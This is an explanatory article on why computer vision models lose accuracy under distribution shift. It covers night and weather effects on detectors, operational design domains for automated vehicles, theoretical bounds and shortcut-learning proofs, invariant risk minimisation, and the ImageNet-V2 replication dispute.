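# How computer vision fails when conditions change, and how far machines understand 3D space and video

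## What distribution shift is and what a vision system has to work out

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images and video, such as which objects are present, where they are, how far away they are and how they move. Modern vision systems learn to do this from examples. Their accuracy depends on how closely the images they process in use resemble those examples, and it often falls when the weather, time of day, location or camera changes. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use. It matters a good deal for cars and robots, because misreading an image can cause them to move wrongly.

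### What a test score measures

A vision model is a mathematical function f with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters, often many millions of them. Its input x is an image or a clip, and its output is a guess at a label y, such as "pedestrian". In training, an algorithm compares each guess with a label that a person has supplied, scores the error with a loss function, and adjusts the parameters so as to lower the average over all n training examples:

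average loss = (1/n) · Σ loss(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

A developer wants a model to have a low average loss over every image it will ever process. Nobody has all those images, so developers use the average loss over a sample instead, as the chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* explains.

A model could lower its average error on the training images by memorising them. To guard against this, developers set aside a random portion of the images before training and measure accuracy on those afterwards. But when both portions come from one collection, they contain the same cities, cameras and seasons, so the held-out score estimates accuracy only on further images from that source. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, state the underlying assumption that training and test examples are drawn independently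 from the same distribution. Test data that satisfy this assumption are called in-distribution, while data from a different source or different conditions are called out-of-distribution.

An anecdote from Dive into Deep Learning shows how the assumption can hide a fault. A company building self-driving cars trained a roadside detector partly on pictures from a game engine. The detector did very well on test pictures from the same engine and was useless in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with one simple texture, and the detector had learned the texture. This is a shortcut feature, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. The test pictures could not expose it, because the shortcut worked just as well on them. (The chapter gives neither the company's name nor any figures, so the story illustrates the mechanism without measuring it.)

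No training method can protect against every possible change. Suppose the images stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. Nothing in the unlabelled images would reveal the switch, so no algorithm could adjust to it. Any claim that a model will cope with new conditions therefore depends on assuming that something stays fixed.

### Four kinds of shift

Let p(x, y) be the probability that image x occurs with label y. It factors as either p(x) · p(y | x) or p(y) · p(x | y), where the bar means "given". *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), a thesis on language models, classifies distribution shifts by which of these factors changes, and the same classification applies to images.

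In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, while the probability of each label given the input, p(y | x), stays the same. A car's vision system trained on daytime images receives darker images at night, but the correct label for a pedestrian is still "pedestrian". The labels can be uncertain, as long as their probabilities don't change. If a dark shape by the kerb has a 0.7 probability of being a person in training, the same image must have the same probability in use. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) treats labels as probabilities to allow for labelling errors and hidden causes.

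In label shift, p(y) changes but p(x | y) does not: the classes become more or less common, while members of each class look the same as before. For example, there are more pedestrians near a school at half past three, but each looks much like pedestrians elsewhere. Label shift also occurs in studies designed to measure something else. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (Mahin, Das and colleagues, 2026) trained object detectors on clear daytime scenes and tested them at night. By the paper's object counts, people made up about 10% of the labelled objects in training and about 29% in the night test, so the mix of classes changed along with the light.

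Concept shift is a change in p(y | x), so the same image now has a different correct answer. In most of the United States, a driver may turn right at a red light after a full stop, but in New York City this is illegal unless a sign permits it. A model that decides whether a car may turn therefore needs to give different answers for identical images in the two places. Concept shift can also come from labelling, if one team labels a person on a scooter as a pedestrian and another as a rider. Dive into Deep Learning calls concept shift much harder to correct in a principled way, since in the extreme case the only remedy is to collect new labels and retrain.

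Subpopulation shift concerns the proportions of a mixture. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with real shifts, treat all data as a blend of domains, where a domain is a set of images sharing a source or condition. If P_d is the distribution within domain d and q_d its share, then

P(train) = Σ q_d(train) · P_d and P(test) = Σ q_d(test) · P_d

In subpopulation shift, every test domain also occurs in training, but in a different proportion. A taxi fleet that recorded its training data mostly by day, for example, would face this shift if it started a late-night service. Koh and colleagues use the term domain generalisation for the harder case, in which the test domains never occur in training. They add that real problems often fall in between, with a domain present in training but very rare.

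### A worked example: day and night

Take a detector that is right on 95% of day scenes and 60% of night scenes. If a tenth of the test scenes are at night, its score is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%

and if half are at night, it is

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%

The detector is the same in both cases, and so is its accuracy on day scenes and on night scenes. Its overall accuracy differs by 14 points only because the mix of scenes has changed. In general, the score is 95 − 35n per cent, where n is the share of night scenes, so an overall figure means little without n.

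Changing the mix of day and night scenes can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose a second detector is right on 90% of day scenes and 75% of night scenes. It scores 88.5% on the first test, below the first detector, and 82.5% on the second test, above it. The two tie when a quarter of the scenes are at night. This is a good reason to report accuracy for each domain separately, and Koh and colleagues typically judge models under subpopulation shift by their accuracy on the worst domain.

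### The tasks

The correct output for a scene depends on the task. Classification assigns a label to a whole image. Detection draws a box around each object and names it. Segmentation labels every pixel, for example as road, kerb, sky or car. Depth estimation gives the distance to each point in the scene. Tracking follows each object from frame to frame and keeps its identity when a van passes in front of it. In video question answering, the system answers a question about a clip in ordinary words, such as whether the cyclist passed before the van moved off.

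Researchers usually judge a detector's predicted box by intersection over union, which is the area it shares with the hand-drawn box divided by the total area the two cover. Under mAP50, a box is correct when this ratio is at least 0.5 and the predicted class is right. mAP50 combines precision (the share of predicted boxes that are correct) with recall (the share of real objects that the detector finds), and averages over the classes.

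On this measure, the five detectors that Mahin and colleagues trained lost 50% to 63% of their clear-day score at night, 19% to 35% in rain, and at most 3% in fog. The clear scenes came from one dataset, BDD100K, and the night, rain and fog scenes from another, ACDC, so the camera and the roads changed along with the light and weather. The small loss in fog suggests that the change of dataset was not the main cause of the loss at night, unless the fog scenes happened to be easy. The size of the night loss is less certain than its direction, because the night images contain only 22 trucks and 57 buses. Each of the four classes has equal weight in the average, so half of the night score depends on those 79 vehicles.

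Whether a shift does harm can depend on the task. Koh and colleagues also used BDD100K, but asked only which of nine kinds of object were present in the image. Their model scored 87.1% on a mixture of day and other scenes and 89.7% on non-daytime scenes alone. They attribute the lack of a drop to the task, because recognising tail lights is easier than drawing an accurate box around a dark car. But their training set was also roughly half non-daytime, whereas the detectors in the other study were trained on no night scenes, so we can't separate the two explanations by comparing the studies.

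A detector's confidence scores do not necessarily warn of failure either. In Mahin and colleagues' study, the confidence scores of the three YOLO-family detectors still closely matched the share of correct boxes at night, with an average gap under 0.03. But this check covers only the boxes a detector draws. Each of the three found 5 of the 22 trucks and drew no box for the other 17, so those 17 had no confidence score.

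### The sensors

A camera records the colour and texture that a system needs to read signs, traffic lights and brake lights, but it does not record depth. A small car nearby and a large one far away can fill the same pixels, so to recover depth from a single image, a system needs to have learned how big things usually are. A camera also depends on light from its surroundings.

Lidar measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. An echo from 30 metres away returns after about a fifth of a microsecond, and millions of such echoes make up a cloud of points in three dimensions. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in darkness, but fog, heavy rain and snow scatter the pulses, and the points don't record colour. Radar does the same with radio waves, which pass through fog far better. It also measures speed directly, from the change in frequency of the echo, but it captures shapes only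 coarsely. Many automated vehicles use cameras, lidar and radar together. Each has its own kinds of shift, since conditions that disable one sensor may barely affect another. A new sensor model or mounting position also changes the data, even on a clear day.

### Specialised and multimodal models

A specialised perception model does one task or a few related ones and produces a fixed form of output, such as bounding boxes or distances. It is usually small enough to run many times a second on a computer in the vehicle, and its developers know what data it was trained on. A multimodal model is larger, takes images or video together with text, and answers in text. It can respond to questions that nobody anticipated, and its training data, often billions of images from the web, cover far more conditions. This breadth makes distribution shift harder to define, because outsiders who cannot inspect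 the training data cannot say with confidence which test images are out-of-distribution.

*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (Mallak and Maalouf, 2026) illustrates the trade-off between handling varied conditions and deciding quickly. Mallak and Maalouf trained small networks to steer a simulated car from camera images, then changed the conditions. The best network without features from a large model succeeded in 57.2% of unfamiliar conditions on average and took about 17 milliseconds per decision. When a similar network used visual features from BLIP-2, a large model trained on images and text, success rose to 88.5%, but each decision took about 2.4 seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 33 metres. Features from CLIP, a lighter model also trained on paired images and text, provided most of the gain, with 86.4% success at roughly four times the small network's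 delay. These systems used only the large models' visual features and produced no text, so they fall between small networks and full vision-language models.

The simulator also let Mallak and Maalouf change one condition at a time, which real recordings rarely allow. Performance fell by about 31% when they moved from day to night or from country roads to the city, and by about 7% in moderate rain. When they combined changes, some pairs partly offset each other, while changing the season and time of day together was especially harmful, so the total loss was not the sum of the separate losses.

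### The operational design domain

Vehicle makers deal with shift partly by limiting where an automated driving system may drive. They design the system for a set of operating conditions, such as roads, weather, speeds and hours, called its operational design domain. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a vocabulary entry from the British standards body, takes its definition from SAE International, the engineering organisation whose scale of driving automation runs from level 0 to level 5. The domain is unlimited only at level 5, according to the specification in iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*.

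Operational design domains differ widely. Under the permits listed in the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025), Mercedes-Benz could deploy its system on certain freeways and highways by day, at up to 40 miles per hour and not in heavy fog, while the robotaxi company Waymo had no limits on hours or speed. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) includes all rain and fog but excludes driverless operation when snow or ice has built up widely on the road.

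Under guidance from the University of York, a vehicle must drive safely inside such a boundary, detect when the conditions no longer hold, and then reach a safe state by stopping or handing control to a person. Detecting the change is partly a perception problem, since a car may have to judge how thick fog is with sensors that the fog impairs. California DMV rules also require a manufacturer to certify at least 50,000 autonomous test miles throughout the intended domain before deployment. How those miles are divided between noon and midnight matters for the same reason as in the sum above.

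Data can still change within a boundary of this sort. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) compares road-test recordings from one week to the next and traces differences to new routes with more U-turns, large vehicles cutting in more often, and temporary roadworks. All of these can occur on roads and in weather that the domain includes.

### Kinds of evidence

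Natural shift of this kind differs from deliberate attack, in which someone designs an image or object to make a model fail.

Evidence on natural shift ranges from proofs to crash reports. Theory can bound the loss of accuracy, given assumptions about what stays fixed. Rebuilt test sets, made by repeating the original collection procedure with new images, show whether models still reach their published scores. They also let researchers measure effective robustness, a model's accuracy under shift beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts. Software that adds noise, blur or fog isolates one cause at a time, but the resulting images are less realistic. Experiments that vary the training data or the method test possible remedies. For three-dimensional structure, researchers compare a model's estimates with measured distances and shapes, and driving datasets extend the comparison to other cities,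 weather and sensors. Researchers mostly test multimodal models with written questions about space, time and motion, which a model may answer correctly by making a good guess. All these tests use fixed images or clips. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it encounters next, so small errors can build on one another. Investigations, recalls and crash rates of vehicles on public roads give the most direct evidence about safety, but perception is seldom the only possible cause of a crash.

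## What theory says about why accuracy falls

Accuracy can fall in new conditions for two reasons. The images may contain less information about the scene, as in dense fog, or they may contain enough information, but the model fails to use it. Better training can help a model use what an image contains, but it can't restore detail that never reached the sensor. Most of the theory concerns the second reason, in particular why training leads a model to rely on cues that later stop working.

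### Lost information and unused information

Suppose a pedestrian's coat differs from the road behind it by 100 of a camera's 256 brightness levels on a clear day, and fog halves this contrast every 10 metres. At 70 metres the difference is 100/2⁷, or about 0.8 of a level, and rounding removes most of it. Images with and without the pedestrian are then almost identical, and no classifier can reliably tell them apart.

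The lowest error that any classifier could achieve on a distribution is called the Bayes error. Fog raises it. Whatever error a model makes beyond that minimum comes from information that it failed to use:

error in use = Bayes error in use + error from unused information

A test score gives only the total. The detectors that Mahin and colleagues tested at night, for example, may have done badly because dark images are noisy or because their training set had no night scenes. One way to find out is to train an identical model in the new conditions and test it on the same images. If it does well, the information was there. (If it does badly, the question stays open, since the fault may lie with the model.)

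Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) used a comparison of this kind in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*. In one experiment, they blended a handwritten digit into the corner of every photograph. They trained one network on photographs with random digits and an identical network on photographs in which the digit usually matched the class, then tested both on photographs with random digits. Any extra error by the second network was a failure to use information that the first network had extracted from the same photographs.

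### The Ben-David bound

The best-known theoretical limit on the loss comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider a yes-or-no labelling task, a source domain S that supplies the training data, and a target domain T where the model will work. Let H be the set of classifiers that training could produce. Then for every classifier h in H,

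target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½ · d(S, T) + λ

The source error is the ordinary in-distribution error, which a held-out test set estimates. The divergence d(S, T) measures how differently the two domains look to the classifiers in H. To compute it, take two classifiers h and h′, find how often they disagree on source images and on target images, and take the gap. The divergence is twice the largest gap that any pair in H produces:

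d(S, T) = 2 · max | P_S(h ≠ h′) − P_T(h ≠ h′) |

The last term, λ, is the sum of source error and target error for the best joint classifier, the member of H that makes this sum smallest. It is large when no single classifier in H works well in both domains.

To prove the bound, let h\* be the best joint classifier. On the target, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Adding these up gives the bound.

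Disagreements don't depend on the true labels, so developers can estimate the divergence from unlabelled images. They can't estimate λ this way. In the earlier case, where the images stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped, the divergence is zero, but λ is 1 because every classifier that is right about a source image is wrong about the same image in the target. Dense fog also raises λ, since every classifier does badly on foggy images. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) similarly notes that nobody can estimate or control the corresponding term in a related bound without target labels.

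The bound is correct, but it is usually far too loose to predict accuracy. For example, average brightness separates day images from night images almost perfectly. If H contains two classifiers that disagree on dark images and agree on bright ones, half the divergence is close to 1, and the bound permits an error of 100%, even for a detector that works well in the dark.

*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) gives two reasons for this looseness. The bound has to hold for every classifier in H at once, although a developer cares about only one. It also allows for the worst possible labelling of the target images. Labels chosen to make a model fail would reduce its accuracy in new conditions to exactly 0%, but real labels are not chosen that way.

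Their own method starts from the trained classifier and trains a second one, a critic, to agree with it on source images and disagree with it on target images. If even the critic can't disagree much on the target, the classifier's error there is probably low. Apart from a small allowance for sampling, the bound is

target error ≤ source error + (disagreement on target − disagreement on source)

The bound holds if the true labels produce a gap no larger than the critic's. Across 11 vision datasets, it was valid in 98.9% of cases for networks with ordinary features, and it differed from the true error by 15 percentage points on average. A rival method that estimates accuracy from the model's confidence was closer, at 6.7 points, but it underestimated the error in 70% of cases. Some training methods make source and target features hard to tell apart, which also makes it hard for a critic to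 disagree. Rosenfeld and Garg expected the bound to fail more often for networks trained this way, and it was valid in only 75% of cases.

### A worked example of a shortcut

These bounds limit how much accuracy a model can lose, but they don't explain why it would learn the wrong cue. Shortcut features explain much of this. Suppose a model has to tell cows from camels using two cues, the background (grass or sand) and the animal's shape. The background indicates the right animal 95% of the time in training but only 50% of the time in use, which is no better than chance. Shape indicates the right animal 90% of the time in both. If the two cues' errors are independent, the images divide as follows.

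| Which cue is right | Share in training | Share in use |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 85.5% | 45% |
| Background only | 9.5% | 5% |
| Shape only | 4.5% | 45% |
| Neither | 0.5% | 5% |

A model that follows the background has a training error of 5%, against 10% for one that follows shape. Combining the cues doesn't help, because when they conflict in training, the background is right about two times in three (9.5% of images against 4.5%), so the best rule is always to follow the background. Minimising training error therefore produces a model that is right 95% of the time in tests from the same source and 50% of the time in use. A model that followed shape would be right 90% of the time in both.

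The example also shows how loose the Ben-David bound is. If H contains only these two rules, which disagree on 14% of training images and 50% of images in use, half the divergence is 0.36. The best joint classifier is the shape rule, with λ = 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. For the background rule, the bound is 0.05 + 0.36 + 0.20 = 61%, and its true error is 50%. For the shape rule, the bound is 66%, and its true error is 10%. Both bounds are valid, but they rank the two rules in the wrong order. With the shape rule as critic, the critic method gives 0.05 + 0.36 = 41% for the background rule. This is below the true 50%, so the method's assumption fails in this case, although a real critic has many more features to work with.

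### Geometric and statistical skews

In the worked example, the model relies on the background because shape is an imperfect cue, but models also rely on backgrounds when shape identifies the animal every time. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) investigated why in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, using deliberately easy tasks in which the reliable cue always gives the right label, a straight boundary separates the classes, and the unreliable cue takes only two values. They studied linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, and found two separate causes.

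The geometric skew concerns the size of the weights. Under certain conditions and given unlimited time, gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps to lower the loss) approaches the max-margin classifier. This classifier has the smallest weights that still give every training image a score of at least 1 on the correct side of the boundary. In experiments on handwritten digits and small photographs, Nagarajan and colleagues found that fitting more images requires larger weights, perhaps because a bigger sample includes harder examples. A classifier that uses only shape must fit every image with its shape weights. If it also uses the background to fit the majority (cows on grass and camels on sand), its shape weights need to fit only the minority and can be much smaller.

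Let r be the size of the shape weights needed for the minority alone, divided by the size needed for all the images. With the background coded as +1 or −1, the weight w on the background satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

If r = 0.04, w is at least 0.6. Swapping the background then changes the score by at least 1.2, enough to misclassify any training image with a score of 1. As r rises to 1, the upper limit on w falls to 0 and the classifier stops using the background.

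The statistical skew arises because training stops after a finite time. At the start, every image has about the same loss, so the first steps change the background weight in proportion to p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, where p is the share of images on which the background matches the label. This factor is 0.9 at p = 0.95 and zero at p = 0.5. Later steps can reverse the early change, but they shrink as the fit improves. The background's influence relative to shape falls only as 1/ln t, where t is training time, so it takes a total of about 1,000,000 units of training to halve the influence that remains after 1,000.

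To test the statistical skew alone, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of an image set, one with an added cue that matched the label and one with the cue reversed. They then duplicated the matching copy until it outnumbered the other by ten to one, which left the geometry unchanged. Neural networks trained on this unbalanced set were still more vulnerable to changes in the cue than networks trained on the balanced set.

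A change in images can also lower accuracy when it is unrelated to the label. In another of their experiments, they added a line to one colour channel of every training photograph, whatever its class. When they brightened the line at test time, as a camera fault might, a network's accuracy fell by at least 27%.

### The XOR theorem

Another explanation, simplicity bias, is that gradient descent finds simple rules before complicated ones, even when the complicated rules are more accurate. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a version of this for a small neural network trained in the normal way. Earlier proofs mostly simplified the network or changed the training procedure.

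Each data point in their model is a list of d numbers, each either +1 or −1. The label is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two numbers, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they match. Neither number alone predicts the label, so the network has to combine them, much as it must combine many pixels to recognise a shape. The third number is the shortcut. It equals the label except in a fraction q of cases, where q is less than half. The other d − 3 numbers are random noise.

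The network has one hidden layer of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces negative results with zero, and contributes to the output through an output weight. Training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with a fresh random batch of examples at each step. The proof divides training into three phases.

1. In a very short opening phase, each neuron's weight on the shortcut comes to have the same sign as its output weight. From then on, the neuron pushes the output towards the shortcut's answer.
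2. The shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The XOR weights can grow at a similar rate, but they start with a push smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase the network's answer is simply the third number.
3. For the rest of training, which is most of it, the network already classifies the majority correctly and with confidence. Those examples therefore generate very little further change. The shortcut weights grow more slowly, and the XOR weights almost stop growing.

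As d increases, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the minority, so the network does worse than guessing on the minority. This happens even with about enough training for the same network to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent.

The theorem requires near-total correlation, with the minority's share q shrinking towards zero faster than 1/log d, though only the last phase of the proof uses this condition. The 95% correlation in the cow and camel example leaves the minority a fixed share, so the theorem doesn't cover it. LaBonte and Muthukumar simulated fixed shares with d = 100. When the minority was 10% of the data, the shortcut still dominated throughout training. With a large enough minority, several neurons began to learn XOR after about 500 steps, and the network split into one group for XOR and another for the shortcut, which was never fully unlearned.

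They also analysed a simplified model of a single neuron, in which the XOR weight grows at a rate of

2q(1 − q) · ln((1 − q)/q)

This is about 0.28 when q is 5% and about 0.014 when q is 0.1%. So in the simplified model, when counterexamples are fifty times rarer, learning the real rule is about twenty times slower. If that carried over to vision, a training set in which a few per cent of the cows are on sand would be much better than one in which almost none are.

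### Compression and the neural tangent kernel

Two other 2026 papers explain the same preference in different ways. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A description has two parts, the rule itself and the corrections needed where the rule is uncertain or wrong:

total cost = bits to describe the rule + N · (average bits per label, given the rule)

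where N is the number of training examples. With few examples the cost of the rule dominates, so a simple shortcut wins. With many, the cost per label dominates and the most predictive rule wins.

Suppose shape were right 99% of the time instead of 90%. Encoding a label would then take about 0.08 bits given shape, compared with 0.29 bits given a background that is right 95% of the time. If the shape rule took 10,000 more bits to describe than the background rule, the bits saved on labels would make up for that after roughly 49,000 images. At the original 90%, however, a label takes 0.47 bits given shape, so the background rule gives the shorter total description however many images from the same source are added.

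More data can even do harm if the most predictive rule is complicated and works only in the training environments. Marty and colleagues tested both cases on handwritten digits with a misleading colour and a small watermark. The watermark predicted the label very well, but a network had to memorise many patterns to use it. As N grew, networks switched from colour to shape in one set of tests and from shape to the watermark in another. The predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The theory assumes that each rule uses a separate feature, but real networks blended features around each switch.

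*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) looks instead at the speed of learning. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) describes how a training step on one image changes the network's output on another. In a very wide network, the kernel stays fixed during training, and the output separates into patterns, called eigenfunctions, that are learned independently. Each pattern has an eigenvalue κ that sets how fast it is learned. With learning rate η, the error remaining in a pattern after time t is proportional to e^(−ηκt). If one pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of another, its error falls to about a thousandth of its initial value in the time the other's takes to halve.

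Lim and colleagues proved that, for linear networks and clustered data, patterns associated with larger clusters have larger eigenvalues. If most cows in the training images stand on grass, the network learns the grass first. The larger cluster also keeps more influence after training, provided that the examples within clusters vary. For example, two clusters might contain 95% and 5% of the data, with their centres at distance 1 from the origin in perpendicular directions. The researchers' formula gives the larger cluster about ten times the influence of the smaller if each has a variance of 1, but equal influence if there is no variance.

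Lim and colleagues showed that a network can still learn a boundary that follows the shortcut when a penalty on large outputs stops it from maximising its margins. Max-margin behaviour therefore can't be the only cause, so the geometric explanation is incomplete. Their evidence from real photographs is weaker. They found that a standard network's kernel matched the "shortcut labels" better than the true ones, but they had chosen those labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so some match was likely.

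The compression and kernel accounts predict different effects from more data. In the compression account, a model with enough data can stop relying on a simple shortcut if the real cue is more predictive. The kernel analysis assumes unlimited data, yet the larger cluster still keeps its influence. The difference may arise because the kernel proofs use linear networks, which can't represent every rule that a deeper network can. Either way, changing the mix of examples looks like a safer remedy than adding more examples in the same mix.

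### Invariant risk minimisation

If a shortcut's reliability varies from place to place, a training method might detect it by comparing places. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced a method based on this idea, called invariant risk minimisation (IRM). Developers divide the training data into environments, such as different cities, and IRM looks for a set of features on which the same classifier is the best possible in every environment.

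Suppose the background predicts the label correctly 95% of the time in one city and 80% in another, while shape does so 90% of the time in both. Seeing grass should then put the odds of a cow at 19 to 1 in the first city and 4 to 1 in the second, while seeing a cow's shape should put them at 9 to 1 in both. Only shape meets the condition that the best use of a feature be the same in both cities, so IRM should rely on it, even though ordinary training on the first city alone would rely on the background.

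The exact condition is hard to enforce, so the practical version adds a penalty to the average loss. For each environment, the penalty measures how much a small change to the classifier would lower the loss there. The penalty is zero when the classifier is the best for every environment.

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) worked out when invariant risk minimization (IRM) succeeds. In their model, some features have the same relation to the label everywhere, while d_e environmental features change from one environment to the next. They assume unlimited data from each of E environments. If the features combine linearly into the observed data, IRM finds the right classifier when E is greater than d_e. When E is d_e or less, its solution relies on environmental features. A classifier that uses only those features can even achieve a lower training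 loss than the right one.

This condition is hard to meet for images, because weather, light, road surface, buildings and camera settings could easily amount to hundreds of environmental features, and few datasets have hundreds of distinct environments. *Invariant Risk Minimization* had already given a pessimistic guarantee, which required the number of environments to grow in line with the number of parameters in the feature extractor, although two environments were often enough in its experiments. It did not prove a guarantee for the non-linear case.

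Rosenfeld and colleagues then showed that the non-linear case can fail badly. They proved that a classifier exists that almost minimises the penalised loss and behaves almost exactly like the right one on the training environments, but gives the same answers as an ordinarily trained model on nearly all images from a sufficiently different environment. If the environmental cues reverse there, its accuracy is close to zero. The objective can't rule this classifier out, but the proof doesn't show that training would find it.

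In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found that even in much simpler settings, the practical version of invariant risk minimization (IRM) can miss the intended invariance on problems very like those that motivated it. It can then do worse in new environments than ordinary training. It is also very sensitive to which examples are in the sample. Training experiments are needed to show whether such methods help on real images.

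### From small networks to large ones

How far these results apply to large models depends on the kind of result. The counterexamples show that IRM can fail even with unlimited data and a simple linear model, which rules out a general guarantee that it works, and using a larger network doesn't change that. Proofs about training cover only the networks and data they describe. The XOR theorem covers one hidden layer and a single shortcut, while the kernel results assume linear networks, and some assume infinitely wide ones. None of these proofs shows that a multimodal model with billions of parameters will rely on background over shape.

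Pretraining is a particularly important difference. The networks in the XOR theorem start from small random weights, so neither the shortcut nor the real rule has much of an advantage at first. A large model has usually trained on many other images before it learns a new task, and it may already have features for shape. Marty and colleagues suggest that this shortens the description of the shape rule, so that a model would adopt it after fewer examples. By the same argument, pretraining could also shorten the description of a complicated but unreliable rule, so that a model would adopt that rule sooner.

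Experiments on practical networks support part of the theory. Tsoy and Konstantinov divided each of four standard image classifiers into six blocks of layers, then retrained some blocks on clean data and others on data with a shortcut. No single block accounted for the whole loss of accuracy. The early layers mostly picked up the shortcut, while the later ones mostly lost the features that identify the object. This broadly fits the idea that an easy cue suppresses a harder one, as in the XOR theorem. But the pattern varied considerably between datasets and architectures, even among these fairly small networks, and Tsoy and Konstantinov concluded that remedies aimed at particular layers would have to be tailored to the dataset and architecture.

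The theorems also do not give the accuracy of a particular large model in particular conditions. The linear trend is more useful for that. It is the regular relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy across many models, and researchers found it by testing models on new images.

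## Rebuilt test sets and naturally shifted data

ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and by 2019 researchers had been comparing image classifiers on it for almost ten years. That year, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the test set with new images and ran existing models on them.

### Rebuilding ImageNet

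ImageNet's creators gathered photographs from Flickr and other image searches, then paid workers on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk to pick out those that showed the right object. Recht and colleagues repeated both steps, taking Flickr photographs from a similar period and showing workers grids of 48 images with the definition of a class. At least ten workers judged each image. The share who selected it is called its selection frequency, a rough measure of how easily people recognise the object.

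The grids also contained some original ImageNet images, so the team could estimate the distribution of selection frequencies in each class. They drew ten new images per class to match that distribution and checked the labels by hand. The resulting 10,000 images make up ImageNet-V2.

Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, from 56.5% to 44.0%. The sampling error for 10,000 images is only about one point either way, too small to explain these drops.

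Another possible cause was adaptive overfitting, in which researchers gradually tune their models to a test set by using it again and again. Later models had been through more of this tuning, so they should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, the ranking of the models hardly changed, and each extra point on the old set came with about 1.1 points on the new one. In per cent,

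new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder. But they noted that overfitting would not show up in this comparison if it lowered every model's score by the same number of points.

They also built two easier test sets from the same pool of photographs, and accuracy turned out to depend heavily on selection frequency.

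| Test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to ImageNet (ImageNet-V2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten most-selected images per class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The original images had an average selection frequency of 0.71 in the same experiment, so ImageNet-V2 appeared to be a fair match.

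### The dispute over selection

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) argued that it was not. Ten workers give only a noisy estimate of how often people in general would select an image. Suppose seven out of ten select a Flickr photograph. Many search results are poor examples of their class, so the true rate is more likely to be below 70% than above it. ImageNet's images had already passed one round of selection, so for them a score of seven out of ten is more likely to be an underestimate. Matching images on this score therefore pairs clear ImageNet images with slightly less clear new ones.

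In Engstrom and colleagues' simplified model, the rebuilt set is a blend of images like ImageNet's and images like the unfiltered pool. The ImageNet-like share is

n / (n + α + β)

where n is the number of workers per image, and α and β describe the spread of true selection rates in the pool. If α and β are both 2, ten workers give a set that is 71% ImageNet-like, and forty workers give 91%.

To measure the real effect, Engstrom and colleagues showed both sets to new workers, 40 per image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2. After they adjusted for this difference and for the remaining noise, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6, give or take 1.5. The new workers were better paid and had passed a reliability check, which may be why both frequencies were higher than before. But the bias also appeared in the original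 data. When they repeated the matching with five workers' votes per image instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 points to 14.

Biased selection therefore probably accounts for most of the fall. Some of the remaining 3.6 points may come from selection too, because two groups of workers, several years apart, had approved the original images, while only one group had approved the new ones. The relation between old and new accuracy remained linear after the correction, but its slope dropped to 1.01, with an uncertainty of 0.09. This weakens the argument against adaptive overfitting, which relied on a slope above 1.

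Harder images do not fully explain the models' lower accuracy on ImageNet-V2. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, cite an experiment in which people classified ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 images about equally well.

### Other tests for ImageNet models

Several other test sets use ImageNet's classes, but their images differ more from its photographs. ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes, and 113 of its 313 classes match ImageNet's. One critic found possible labelling errors in it, but models still lost substantial accuracy after he allowed for them. ImageNet-R contains 30,000 paintings, cartoons and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-Sketch has about 51,000 sketches covering all 1,000.

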